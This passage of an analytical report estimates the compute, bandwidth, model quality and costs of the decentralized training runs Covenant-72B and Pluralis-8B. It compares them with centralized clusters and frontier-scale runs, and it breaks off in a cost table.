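
6 × 72 billion × 179 million ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per round

7.7 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

A calculation from the published batch size and the average number of contributors gives a slightly higher result, about 7 × 10¹⁶. The difference may come from failed uploads, for which Covenant AI corrected its token counts. Those counts are estimates, because participants send only their updates and the network can't measure how much text they processed.

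Even the higher figure equals the speed of only about 175 H100s at the 40 percent utilization of Meta's Llama run. The nodes contributing to an average round had 135 B200s with a combined peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so their utilization was between 20 and 23 percent. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent, but this is the share of time that the nodes were not exchanging updates. The network evidently lost far more speed inside the servers than between them. The fixed window may be one reason, since a server that finishes its 30 steps early has to wait for the others.

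This estimate conflicts with Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for December 2025, which is about 13 times as high. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days. At 1,270 seconds per round it would have taken 91 days, and it actually took longer, so a sustained speed anywhere near Epoch AI's figure is impossible. Epoch AI's article of 29 December still described the run as under way, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had announced its completion by 9 February 2026 at the latest. Epoch AI's figure equals the peak speed of 25 such servers in 8-bit arithmetic (25 × 8 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵), so it may describe what the hardware could do in theory, though this is only a guess.

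The correction widens the estimated gap to the frontier. Epoch AI compared Templar with a leading data center that could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and found a 300-fold gap. With the lower speed for Templar, the gap was more than 4,000-fold. Counting chips gives a similar gap for late 2026. The nodes that submitted updates in an average round, including those whose updates were rejected, had about 195 B200s in total, or 440 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has more than 3,000 times as many H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower estimate for the frontier, would have taken Covenant AI's network about 450 years.

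### The communication figures don't add up

The most impressive figure the developers report is an average exchange time of 70 seconds. They attribute it to SparseLoCo's compression and assume that no node uploads faster than 110 megabits per second (Mbps) or downloads faster than 500 Mbps, but these three figures can't all be right.

At one 14-bit value in 64, a compressed update comes to

72 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.75 gigabits

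At 110 Mbps, the upload alone takes 143 seconds, and fetching the other nodes' updates takes much longer. With 20 contributors:

19 × 15.75 gigabits ÷ 500 Mbps ≈ 600 seconds

So an exchange at the stated speeds should take at least ten minutes. To download everything in 70 seconds, a node would need a connection faster than 4 gigabits per second.

The time is probably right and the speeds wrong. Covenant AI's early progress report separately gives a communication overhead of 6 percent, which fits 70 seconds in a round of 1,270. The developers may have confused megabits with megabytes. If the limits were 110 and 500 megabytes per second, eight times as fast, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, or 63 with the average number of contributors. The same change would also fix the figures for an earlier model with 8 billion parameters. The developers report exchanges of 12 seconds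 for that model, but with the same compression, its upload alone should take 16 seconds at 110 Mbps. Alternatively, the nodes may have had faster connections than the developers assumed. Covenant AI does not seem to have published a correction.

Four gigabits per second is ordinary in a data center but about 14 times the median US home download speed. On a median home connection, one exchange would take about 20 minutes, 4 for the upload and 16 for the downloads. A home computer with eight B200s would spend as much time waiting as training.

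Lidin and colleagues stress that Covenant-72B's exchanges were about seven times as fast as INTELLECT-1's, although the model was seven times as large. INTELLECT-1 sent every value at 8 bits, and with ordinary averaging each of its nodes sent and received roughly 160 gigabits per exchange. A node in Covenant-72B sent only a tenth of that but received up to 300 gigabits, almost twice as much. The 146-fold compression made the larger model possible, but the shorter exchange times must be due largely to better connections.

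Because every node downloads every update, the updates stay separate, and a validator can test each one and decide whether its author should be paid. If the updates were averaged first, the validator couldn't tell who had contributed what. But the amount each node downloads grows with the number of nodes, and total traffic grows with the square of that number.

This is manageable with 20 nodes, but at Covenant-72B's speed per node, a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need about 28,000. Even if the model were no larger than Covenant-72B, each node would have to download 55 terabytes after every 20 minutes of training, which would take about 31 hours at 4 gigabits per second. This limit comes from Covenant-72B's design and doesn't apply to all pooled clusters. A node could consist of hundreds of chips instead of eight, but that would exclude most of the people who could join Covenant-72B.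 Alternatively, central servers could add up the updates, but participants would have to trust whoever runs those servers.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B mainly with two centralized models of similar size: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from July 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project released in 2024. After fine-tuning for chat, Covenant-72B did better than LLaMA-2-70B on 8 of 13 benchmarks and better than K2 on 4. These are some of the scores, in percent:

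| Benchmark | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 63.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.2 | 79.0 | 63.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 40.7 | 45.5 | 64.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 63.2 | 69.8 | 55.0 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 39.7 |

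This is less remarkable than it first seems. LLaMA-2-70B learned from 2 trillion tokens and took about 1.75 times as much compute, but as Lidin and colleagues point out, the models also differ in their training text, tokenization and other details of the training recipe. Covenant-72B benefited from later research. Most of its text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA 2. Its best results, in following instructions and competition mathematics, probably owe a lot to newer fine-tuning data.

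For the final 14 billion tokens of pretraining, a little over 1 percent of the total, Covenant AI switched to a selected mixture of text that included instructions, code and mathematics. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on several easier benchmarks fell slightly. Part of the model's performance therefore comes from good data, which a centralized developer could use just as well.

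The comparison with K2 is more informative because K2's developers published checkpoints from different stages of training. Covenant AI compared its first checkpoint with K2 at similar points in training and found it ahead on two sets of science questions and slightly behind on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. K2 also used different data, so the comparison doesn't measure learning efficiency. But the results suggest that splitting the work among 20 replicas did not greatly harm performance, which fits the small penalties that Charles and colleagues measured for a few replicas of a large model.

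Covenant-72B clearly surpassed earlier decentralized models. According to Covenant AI, even its first checkpoint beat two completed runs on every benchmark it tested. But the model was far behind others of its own time. Jack Clark judged in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, that it would have been respectable in 2023 or 2024 but was dated by 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the scores support his judgment.

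### What became of the developer and its network

Covenant AI announced the finished model on 10 March 2026 and left Bittensor a month later. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder and his co-author on the Gauntlet paper, of controlling a network that Steeves presented as decentralized. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports Dare's claim that Steeves had pressured the team during disputes by making large, visible sales of coins. Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million, according to BlockEden.xyz. The price of TAO fell 15 to 28 percent, depending on the source and the period.

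The model remained available after the quarrel because Covenant AI had released it under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change it. The network that trained it continued in a different form. BlockEden.xyz emphasizes that other participants restarted the subnet from the published code, and sees this as proof that Bittensor is decentralized after all. But *Teutonic is live*, published in the Bittensor community newsletter TAO Daily, describes a complete rebuild by Steeves under a new name, Teutonic.

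Teutonic replaced joint training with a contest. Each participant tries to improve the current best model alone, and validators compare the results on 10,000 samples of text. The participant whose model has the lowest loss receives all of the subnet's rewards until somebody does better. This avoids the communication problem because participants don't exchange updates during training. However, it also gives up the main attraction of decentralized training, because the losers' work does not go into the model. Progress from one winner to the next depends on what a single participant can compute, however many compete.

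Steeves announced that the subnet would train a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz expected the run in May 2026. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica would need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of about eleven servers like those used for Covenant-72B. The subnet doesn't seem to have produced such a model so far. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* presents a finished 10-billion-parameter model from the contest, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* describes a somewhat larger one in preparation. greyAll's model card *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* announces a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion parameters, but their values were still random. Only about 7.3 billion of the parameters would be active for each token, so training the model would take about a tenth as much compute per token as training Covenant-72B did.

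Covenant AI said it would continue its work on decentralized training outside Bittensor. Other teams on Bittensor have turned to cheaper hardware. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) says that the Chutes subnet presented a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model at a conference in September 2026. The run used RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, and reportedly cost $6,500. At $2.00 an hour for an H100, $6,500 buys about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1 percent of Covenant-72B's training compute, though gaming cards may have provided more compute for the same money.

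## Pluralis-8B: a run on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis-8B required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas Covenant-72B required a server that costs over half a million dollars. Pluralis Research trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in the 40 days from 14 May to 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports 330 contributor nodes, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. The run is good evidence that a network can train a model too large for any one of its cards. But the network was only about as fast as 40 H100s, and Pluralis itself probably supplied more than half of that speed.

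Training took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ parameters × 5 × 10¹¹ tokens), less than half as much as INTELLECT-1. Avraham and colleagues report 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, probably because they include the extra computation for long texts that the formula leaves out.

### Why small cards need a pipeline

At about 16 bytes per parameter, training Pluralis-8B takes 138 gigabytes of memory, and the best gaming cards have 24 or 32.

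Pluralis therefore split the model's 32 layers into seven consecutive stages and gave each card one stage. The five middle stages, the only ones open to contributors, each have four layers and about 900 million parameters, which take up roughly 14.5 gigabytes. Agora, the software behind the run, also keeps the optimizer state in the computer's ordinary memory, so the card has room for the text it is processing. About 16 cards hold copies of each middle stage, and each card processes different text.

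In 2024, Long argued that small cards can handle large models this way, because a single layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Training needs roughly eight times as much memory, so one layer would just fit on a 24-gigabyte card. A layer twice as wide has four times as many parameters and would not fit, unless the system kept much of the data in slower memory or split the layer across machines.

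A pipeline also has to send activations from stage to stage. Each sequence of 4,096 tokens leaves a stage as a table with 5,120 numbers per token:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

At 200 Mbps, the minimum speed for joining, the transfer would take 3.4 seconds. A card in a middle stage typically computes for less than 0.3 seconds at a time, so it would be idle more than 90% of the time.

Agora shrinks the table about a hundredfold, to 6.7 megabits, which takes 0.03 seconds to send. It can do this because each layer in a language model adds to the numbers it receives rather than replacing them. Pluralis restricts every layer to adding along the same 51 or so directions, out of 5,120 possible, so a machine needs to send only 51 numbers per token. The next machine knows the directions and the token's fixed starting values, so it can restore all 5,120 numbers exactly. The gradients sent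 back are compressed the same way, also without loss. This restriction makes the model less flexible. It has the shape of a 12-billion-parameter model, but training can adjust only 8.6 billion parameters.

With this compression, bandwidth was no longer the main problem. Above the 200 Mbps minimum, contributors with faster connections did not process more text. Latency mattered more. Contributors with a delay of 60 to 80 milliseconds processed about 40 percent less text than those with a delay under 20 milliseconds. But half of the low-latency cards were L40S data-center cards and none of the high-latency cards were, so some of the difference comes from the hardware.

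### Coping with churn

Copies of the same stage drift apart for the same reason that replicas do. Every 20 steps, the copies average 5 percent of their parameters while they continue training, so they average each parameter once every 400 steps.

A new contributor first downloads a saved version of its stage, which is usually out of date. For 400 steps it only receives averaged parameters. For another 100 it also processes text to warm up its optimizer, but its own parameters still don't count toward the average. At about 50 seconds per step, catching up takes almost seven hours. About 61 contributors were connected at a time, and there were 669 arrivals in five weeks, so the average stay was about three days. Contributors therefore spent almost a tenth of their time catching up.

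Training suffers little when a card leaves, because a card stores nothing about a sequence once it has passed the result on. Separate programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, hold the intermediate results and route each sequence through the stages. They send more work to faster cards and skip any that stop responding. Many contributors left at once around step 40,000, and the loss worsened but recovered within a few thousand steps.

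This robustness requires extra hardware. A pipeline is only as fast as its slowest stage, so Pluralis kept more cards in the middle stages than the run needed, in case some left. The cards in the middle stages ran at about 20 percent of their peak speed, compared with 36 to 39 percent in the first and last stages.

### Who supplied the hardware

A total of 330 contributor nodes joined over the course of the run, but Pluralis admitted only 60 at a time, alongside 44 nodes of its own.

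Of the 330 cards, 55 percent were RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22 percent were L40S cards, and the rest were professional workstation cards. By late June, the L40S had become the most common model, at 35 percent of connected contributors, and the two gaming models together had fallen to about 40 percent.

Even the gaming cards were often not in people's homes. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, which is typical of a server and far more than a gaming computer has. Pluralis Research's *Requirements* advises people without a suitable machine to rent one from a cloud company, and *Quick Start* includes instructions for first-time renters. The run therefore falls between a volunteer swarm and a pooled cluster. It shows that gaming cards can do the work over ordinary internet speeds, but it does not show that 330 households took part.

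At this size, the run had more willing contributors than places in the network. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to take part, 404 never got a place, and most refusals happened because the run was full.

Pluralis's own share of the hardware is easy to underestimate. The company ran the first and last stages alone, with 8 and 16 nodes, and had 4 nodes in each middle stage. The published speeds for the first and last stages work out at 504 teraFLOP per second (TFLOP/s, or 10¹² FLOP per second) for each node, exactly the peak speed of an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card throughout:

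44 × 504 TFLOP/s ≈ 22,200 TFLOP/s

That is 56 percent of the network's total of 39,749. The company's cards also ran at higher utilization than the contributors' cards, so they probably did about 60 percent of the arithmetic.

The run's early history also suggests that Pluralis Research supplied a large share of the computing power. On 19 May, around the time the first contributors joined, the company accounted for 92 percent of the combined peak speed, according to its dashboard. The network was already processing 122,000 tokens per second. It later settled at about 170,000, with 60 contributors and fewer nodes from Pluralis.

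Pluralis also controlled the rest of the system. It ran the trainers, decided who could join, and computed all the averages on its own machines, because an unreliable contributor computing them could have spoiled a round for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They also say that no single party ever has the complete model, a property that Pluralis hopes will let contributors share in a model's value. In this run, no contributor had the complete model, but Pluralis did, because it had nodes in every stage and stored the checkpoints.

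### What 4.2 tokens per TFLOP means

Avraham and colleagues report an efficiency of 4.2 tokens per TFLOP, 63 percent of what a centralized H100 system achieves. This measure divides tokens per second by the combined peak speed of all cards, as listed on their specification sheets. A TFLOP here is therefore a trillion operations that the cards could have performed at peak speed, not a trillion that they did perform, so idle time also lowers the result.

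To convert it to utilization, multiply by the arithmetic that each token requires:

6 × 8.6 billion ≈ 0.052 TFLOP per token

4.2 × 0.052 ≈ 22 percent

Avraham and colleagues give 24.2 percent, again probably because they count the extra computation for long texts. The centralized baseline, a test with eight H100s, processed 6.74 tokens per TFLOP at about 40 percent utilization.

For a network of strangers' cards, 63 percent of the baseline is impressive, and Covenant-72B's utilization was no higher even though its nodes were data-center servers. But the percentage doesn't measure the network's size. Its combined peak of 39,749 TFLOP/s equals that of about 40 H100s. At its lower utilization, the network did as much training arithmetic as 22 H100s would at the 40 percent utilization of Meta's Llama run. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each could have trained Pluralis-8B in about a month.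 Covenant-72B's network was about eight times as fast as Pluralis-8B's.

The efficiency figure also doesn't measure how much the model learned from each token. Avraham and colleagues compared its training loss with that of a centralized run, whose loss stayed slightly lower. The centralized run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and used the same restricted layers and partial averaging. The comparison therefore shows that churn and missed averages did little harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions themselves. At 1 billion parameters, models with restricted layers matched a centralized reference over about 10,000 steps, though Avraham and colleagues don't make clear whether that reference had unrestricted layers. They also report no benchmark scores for Pluralis-8B, so it can't be compared directly with other models of its size.

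### Stress tests on a smaller model

Avraham and colleagues used a model with about 1 billion parameters to test how much irregularity this kind of training can tolerate. In the first test, all the machines had the same card, an L40S, but they restricted some of the connections until the slowest machines processed only a tenth as many sequences as the fastest. The loss still stayed close to that of a uniform network. A tenfold difference in how much each machine contributes therefore seems tolerable, at least with 16 copies of each stage. When they added 36 machines with a delay of 80 milliseconds, training slowed for a while and 7 of the machines shut themselves down after repeatedly missing the averaging, but training then recovered.

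The second test made machines fail on purpose during the averaging. Progress slowed noticeably while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed each round, and picked up again once the failing machines were gone. That threshold is a rough estimate from a single run. The live run seems to have stayed well above it most of the time. In the middle stage, which Avraham and colleagues examined in detail, the machines doing the averaging received an average of 99 to 100 percent of the data. A percentage threshold isn't necessarily harder to meet in a larger network, but failures that hit many machines at once, such as an outage at a cloud company, could push a run below it.

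A third test showed that a pipeline is sensitive to drift. The loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps when a sequence's gradients returned through different copies of the stages than the sequence had used on the forward pass. Agora therefore sends gradients back through the same machines whenever those machines are still available.

### Six million nodes

Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 19,000 times that of Pluralis-8B. With the same efficiency and the same 40 days, a network would need 19,000 times the hardware:

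| | Pluralis-8B | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor nodes over the whole run | 330 | 6 million |
| Cards connected at one time | 104 | 2 million |
| Cards from the operator | 44 | 840,000 |
| Combined peak speed in H100-equivalents | 40 | 760,000 |

The six million include everyone who takes part at some point, so the two million cards connected at one time are a better measure of the hardware. Two million is about 1 percent of the world's gaming cards, but the cards in Pluralis-8B were unusually fast. Matching two million of them would take about 30 million typical gaming cards, most of which have too little memory to join. Extending the run to 100 days would reduce the two million to about 800,000. But both figures assume a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a minimum for the frontier in late 2026. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take 1.6 million cards.

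Scaling up the operator's share would make contributors unnecessary. The operator's 840,000 cards would equal about 420,000 H100s, enough to complete the whole run in 40 days at 40 percent utilization. A decentralized network of this size would have to let contributors run the first and last stages and compute the averages. Avraham and colleagues think the first stage could be light enough for contributors to run, but they haven't tried this in a public run.

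It is also unclear how two million cards could work on one model. If each card held 900 million parameters, as in Pluralis-8B, a trillion-parameter model would need a pipeline of about 1,100 stages, and two million cards would provide about 1,800 copies of each stage. Pluralis-8B never had many more than 16 copies of a stage, and Pluralis decided against adding cards to its slowest stage because more copies would have drifted apart and learned less. At 16 copies per stage, the network could use fewer than 18,000 of its two million cards. With 1,800 copies, Epoch AI's extrapolation again implies a fourfold loss of efficiency, though Agora averages its copies differently and could do better or worse.

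The length of the pipeline is another problem. Pluralis-8B had 745 trainers, each with one sequence in progress, and finished about 41 sequences per second, so a sequence took around 18 seconds to pass through seven stages and back. At the same pace, 1,100 stages would take 47 minutes. If the model still updated every 50 seconds, the gradients would be more than 50 steps out of date when they arrived. Large models tolerate only a few steps of delay, according to findings that Luo and colleagues cite. If the model waited for the gradients before each update, it could complete only about 1,200 steps in 40 days. Sequences spend part of the 18 seconds in queues, which a better design could shorten, but the total time would have to fall nearly twentyfold to reduce the delay to three steps.

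Avraham and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that communication gets easier as models grow. Their main reason is the square-cube law. They add that a fixed network delay matters less when each stage takes longer to compute, and that compression may improve with size. The 1-billion-parameter model needed 40 of 2,048 directions, while Pluralis-8B needed about 51 of 5,120, though they don't claim a general law from two models. The larger problem is that the argument works best if each machine's stage grows with the model, and a home card's memory limits that growth. Beyond that limit, the network needs more stages, which they concede adds delay and coordination.

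Coordination was already difficult with 60 contributors. The machines found one another through a directory spread across the network, and when contributors joined, lookups initially took nine to ten times as long. Pluralis has since moved the directory to its own central server, according to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*. The new design also lets cards send activations directly to one another instead of through trainers. Agora checks that newcomers run an unmodified program, but Pluralis Research's *Overview* lists defenses against hostile participants as future work.

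Pluralis tested the new design in September 2026 with a larger model, Pluralis-13B. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* reports that the model was trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which implies about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of Pluralis-8B's training compute.

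## The cost of one training run on four kinds of hardware

Pluralis-8B's network reached 63 percent of a centralized system's efficiency, so training on home graphics cards saves money only if they cost less than 63 percent as much as H100s for the same speed. At late-2026 rental prices, they cost about 95 percent as much. A run with DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon or Google) about $2 million on its own hardware. The same run would cost about $7 million on a rented cluster and more than $20 million on scattered rented servers or home cards. Home cards would cost less than the rented cluster only if their owners accepted little more than the price of their electricity.

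These estimates all come from one formula:

cost per useful FLOP = hourly price ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization × learning efficiency)

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Learning efficiency is 1 for ordinary training in a single data center, because that is the baseline.

### A rented cluster

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes 2.29 million H100-hours. The hourly price depends on the customer and the length of the rental. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an offer of 128 servers for five years at 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or $2.08 at 7 yuan to the dollar. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers paid $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied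 GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95 by 28 November.

Some cloud companies list much higher prices. Nebius has charged $4.50 since October (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). CoreWeave lists $6.16, but most of its customers have long contracts and don't pay that rate, according to Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

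| Price of an H100 | Per hour | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract in China (offer) | $2.08 | $4.8 million |
| Transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $6.3 million |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $6.8 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $8.1 million |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $10.3 million |
| CoreWeave, list price | $6.16 | $14.1 million |

DeepSeek's published figures offer a check on the formula. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. At an assumed rent of $2.00 an hour, training cost $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or $5.3 million. At the same rent, the formula gives $4.6 million for pretraining, 14 percent less, because it assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their 16-bit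 peak speed, while DeepSeek's ran at about 34 percent.

DeepSeek's price of $2.00 per chip-hour was also reasonable. In September 2026, H800 servers rented for 69,000 yuan a month on annual contracts, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. At that rate, about $1.71 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's total would fall to $4.8 million. DeepSeek's figure and all the estimates here leave out earlier research and experiments.

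### A hyperscaler's own cluster

A hyperscaler pays for its hardware once and doesn't pay anyone else's profit margin. A $38 billion data center implies a price of $32,000 per H100-equivalent, which comes to $0.73 an hour when written off over five years. Electricity adds about $0.05 an hour, assuming 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and Colossus 2's 845 watts per H100-equivalent. With both included, the run costs $1.8 million.

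The largest uncertainty is how long the hardware stays useful. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian market report, says companies disagree over whether to assume three years or longer. A three-year lifetime would raise the cost of the run to $2.9 million, and a six-year lifetime would lower it to $1.5 million. With a five-year lifetime and a 10 percent annual return on the investment, the run would cost $2.3 million. Utilization matters less. Gensyn puts it at 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 and 32 to 36 percent for GPT-4, and blames frequent failures. Even a company with its own cluster loses time to broken machines. Avraham and colleagues note that Llama's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

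The rented cluster is equally efficient, so the whole difference between $1.8 million and $6.8 million comes from the hourly price. The current chip shortage probably accounts for much of that difference.

### Scattered rented servers

DeepSeek-V3 is too large for a single server. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica needs 10.7 terabytes of memory, which takes 17 servers with eight H100s each. Twenty replicas would need 2,720 H100s. Each replica's servers should be in the same building so that activations don't also have to cross the internet.

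Covenant-72B's network ran at 20 to 23 percent utilization, and Epoch AI's extrapolation from the DiLoCo experiments implies a learning efficiency of about 0.56 for 20 replicas. At 22 percent utilization and that learning efficiency, the run takes 7.4 million H100-hours, or 114 days on all 2,720 chips. At $2.95 an hour, it costs $22 million, more than three times as much as on the rented cluster. This ratio is close to Rahman's estimate that ordinary internet links roughly triple the hardware cost at 10²⁵ FLOP.

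The run could cost much less on a better-run network. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early test across two continents, reports 90 to 95 percent "compute utilization". Like Covenant AI's 94.5 percent, this figure evidently subtracts only the time lost to communication. If the servers matched Llama's 40 percent utilization while computing and lost 5.5 percent of their time to communication, overall utilization would be 38 percent. The milder penalty that Charles and colleagues measured at 2.4 billion parameters would imply a learning efficiency of 0.73. With both figures, the run would cost about $10 million.

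To match the cost of the rented cluster, scattered H100s would have to rent for $0.91 an hour at the measured utilization, or about $2.00 in the better case. They should be somewhat cheaper than a cluster because they don't need fast links between buildings, but a two-thirds discount seems unlikely in a market this tight.

### Home graphics cards

An RTX 4090 has a peak speed of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit training arithmetic, a sixth of an H100's. On 3 December 2026, machines with four or eight of these cards rented for about $0.46 per card-hour, according to *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a price-comparison page. At that price, matching one H100's peak speed cost $2.79 an hour, only 5 percent less than renting an actual H100. The older RTX 3090 rented for $0.17 an hour, or $2.39 per H100-equivalent hour.

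The listed 4090s had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount, so ordinary ones may be cheaper. A rental platform in China charged 1.92 yuan ($0.27) for a 4090, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. But H100s are cheaper on long contracts there too, so the comparison changes little.

If each card held as many parameters as in Pluralis-8B, one copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 750 cards, and 20 copies would take 15,000. Those cards would finish the run in 125 days if they matched Pluralis-8B's 22 percent utilization and the scattered servers' learning efficiency. At $0.46 per card-hour, the run would cost $21 million.

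This estimate is generous, because nobody has shown that a pipeline of 750 home cards works. DeepSeek-V3 also uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a card would do about an eighteenth as much arithmetic per token as it would for an ordinary model, while sending about as much data. With Agora's compression, sending a sequence would then take longer than processing it.

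| | Hyperscaler's own cluster | Rented cluster | Scattered rented servers | Home graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $0.78 | $2.95 | $2.95 | $2.79 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Learning efficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP | $0.54 | $2.05 | $6.65 | $6.29 |
| Whole run | $1.8 million | $6.8 million | $22 million | $21 million |
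| Electricity alone | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | $3.7 million |

The table's last row assumes that electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in data centers and 18 cents in homes. It also assumes that each H100 in a rented server draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

### What idle hardware costs

Supporters of decentralized training usually mean idle hardware, not cards rented at market prices. The owner of a gaming computer has already paid for the card, so the only unavoidable cost of training at night is electricity. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, or about 8 cents of electricity an hour at the assumed home rate. An owner who charged only for electricity would be asking less than a fifth of the market rent.

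Even so, the electricity for the whole run would cost $3.7 million, twice the hyperscaler's bill including hardware. Home cards use about ten times as much electricity per useful FLOP as the hyperscaler's chips, and each kilowatt-hour costs three times as much. Cards that often wait for data would draw less than their maximum power, but even at half power, the electricity would cost about as much as the hyperscaler's whole run. The newer RTX 5090 would not help, because it needs about the same energy per FLOP as the 4090. It draws up to 575 watts, according to Mediasat's *Аренда GPU-сервера для ИИ* (2026).

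Home cards can still undercut a rented cluster if their owners accept less than 15 cents per card-hour. At that rate, an owner keeps 7 cents after electricity, or about $200 for running the card day and night for 125 days. Some people would accept that, but others would want more for the noise, the heat, the wear on the card and the evenings when they can't play games. Owners willing to rent out their cards through a marketplace can also compare the offer with the 46 cents per hour that customers pay there.

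Idle H100s would be a much better source of cheap computing than home cards. Each uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour, and at that price scattered servers could complete the run for $0.6 million, a third of the hyperscaler's full cost. But idle H100s are hard to find, and owners have no reason to rent them out for the price of electricity when other customers are waiting. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September.

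SMM reports that a university in China charged its own users 1.2 yuan an hour for a 4090, 38 percent less than the market price on the rental platform. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly because the university's costs and subsidies are different.

Comparison sites also list a few very low prices, but these don't mean that anyone could rent thousands of cards at those rates. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed a 4090 for $0.06 an hour, less than its electricity would cost in a typical US home, and an H100 for $0.158 an hour, about a twentieth of the market price.

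### Networking, checking and duplicated work

Traffic between data centers adds little to the cost of training on scattered servers unless the hosting company charges a lot for it. With Covenant-72B's compression and its rule that every replica downloads every update, 20 replicas would download about 100 petabytes in total. At an assumed 1 cent per gigabyte, that would cost $1 million, or about 5 percent of the cost of the run. Large cloud companies often charge several times as much. Households usually pay a flat rate, so their traffic would be free until the internet provider objected or the owner reached a data cap.

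An open network has to check its participants for cheating, which can be expensive, while an organization that rents all the servers itself has little need to. Almost a third of the updates submitted for Covenant-72B went unused. If the same share went unused in the run on scattered servers, and the network had to pay for all submitted work, the cost would rise from $22 million to $32 million. Bittensor can refuse to pay for updates it rejects, but people who expect to go unpaid for a third of their work will want more for the rest. Checking the work by having two participants do every calculation would double the cost.

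Pluralis kept this cost down by checking participants before they joined instead of repeating their work. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service that tests each machine's hardware and connection, checks that its software is unmodified, and issues a credential that expires unless renewed. These checks use almost no extra computing, but everyone has to trust the company that runs the service.

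*DiLoCoX*, an article by the blockchain company 0G Labs, instead proposes trusted execution environments, in which the chip certifies which program it ran. Nvidia offers this feature on data-center chips but not on its gaming cards.

### The comparison at frontier scale

For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower estimate for the frontier in late 2026, the two centralized options cost about 300 times as much as before. The decentralized ones cost more than 500 times as much, because their learning efficiency falls.

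If parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, a run with 300 times the compute trains a model about 17 times as large. Each replica then needs 17 times the hardware, but the whole network needs about 300 times as much, so the number of replicas also grows 17-fold, from 20 to about 350. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies a learning efficiency of 0.32 with that many replicas.

| | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
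|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own cluster | $1.8 million | $0.5 billion |
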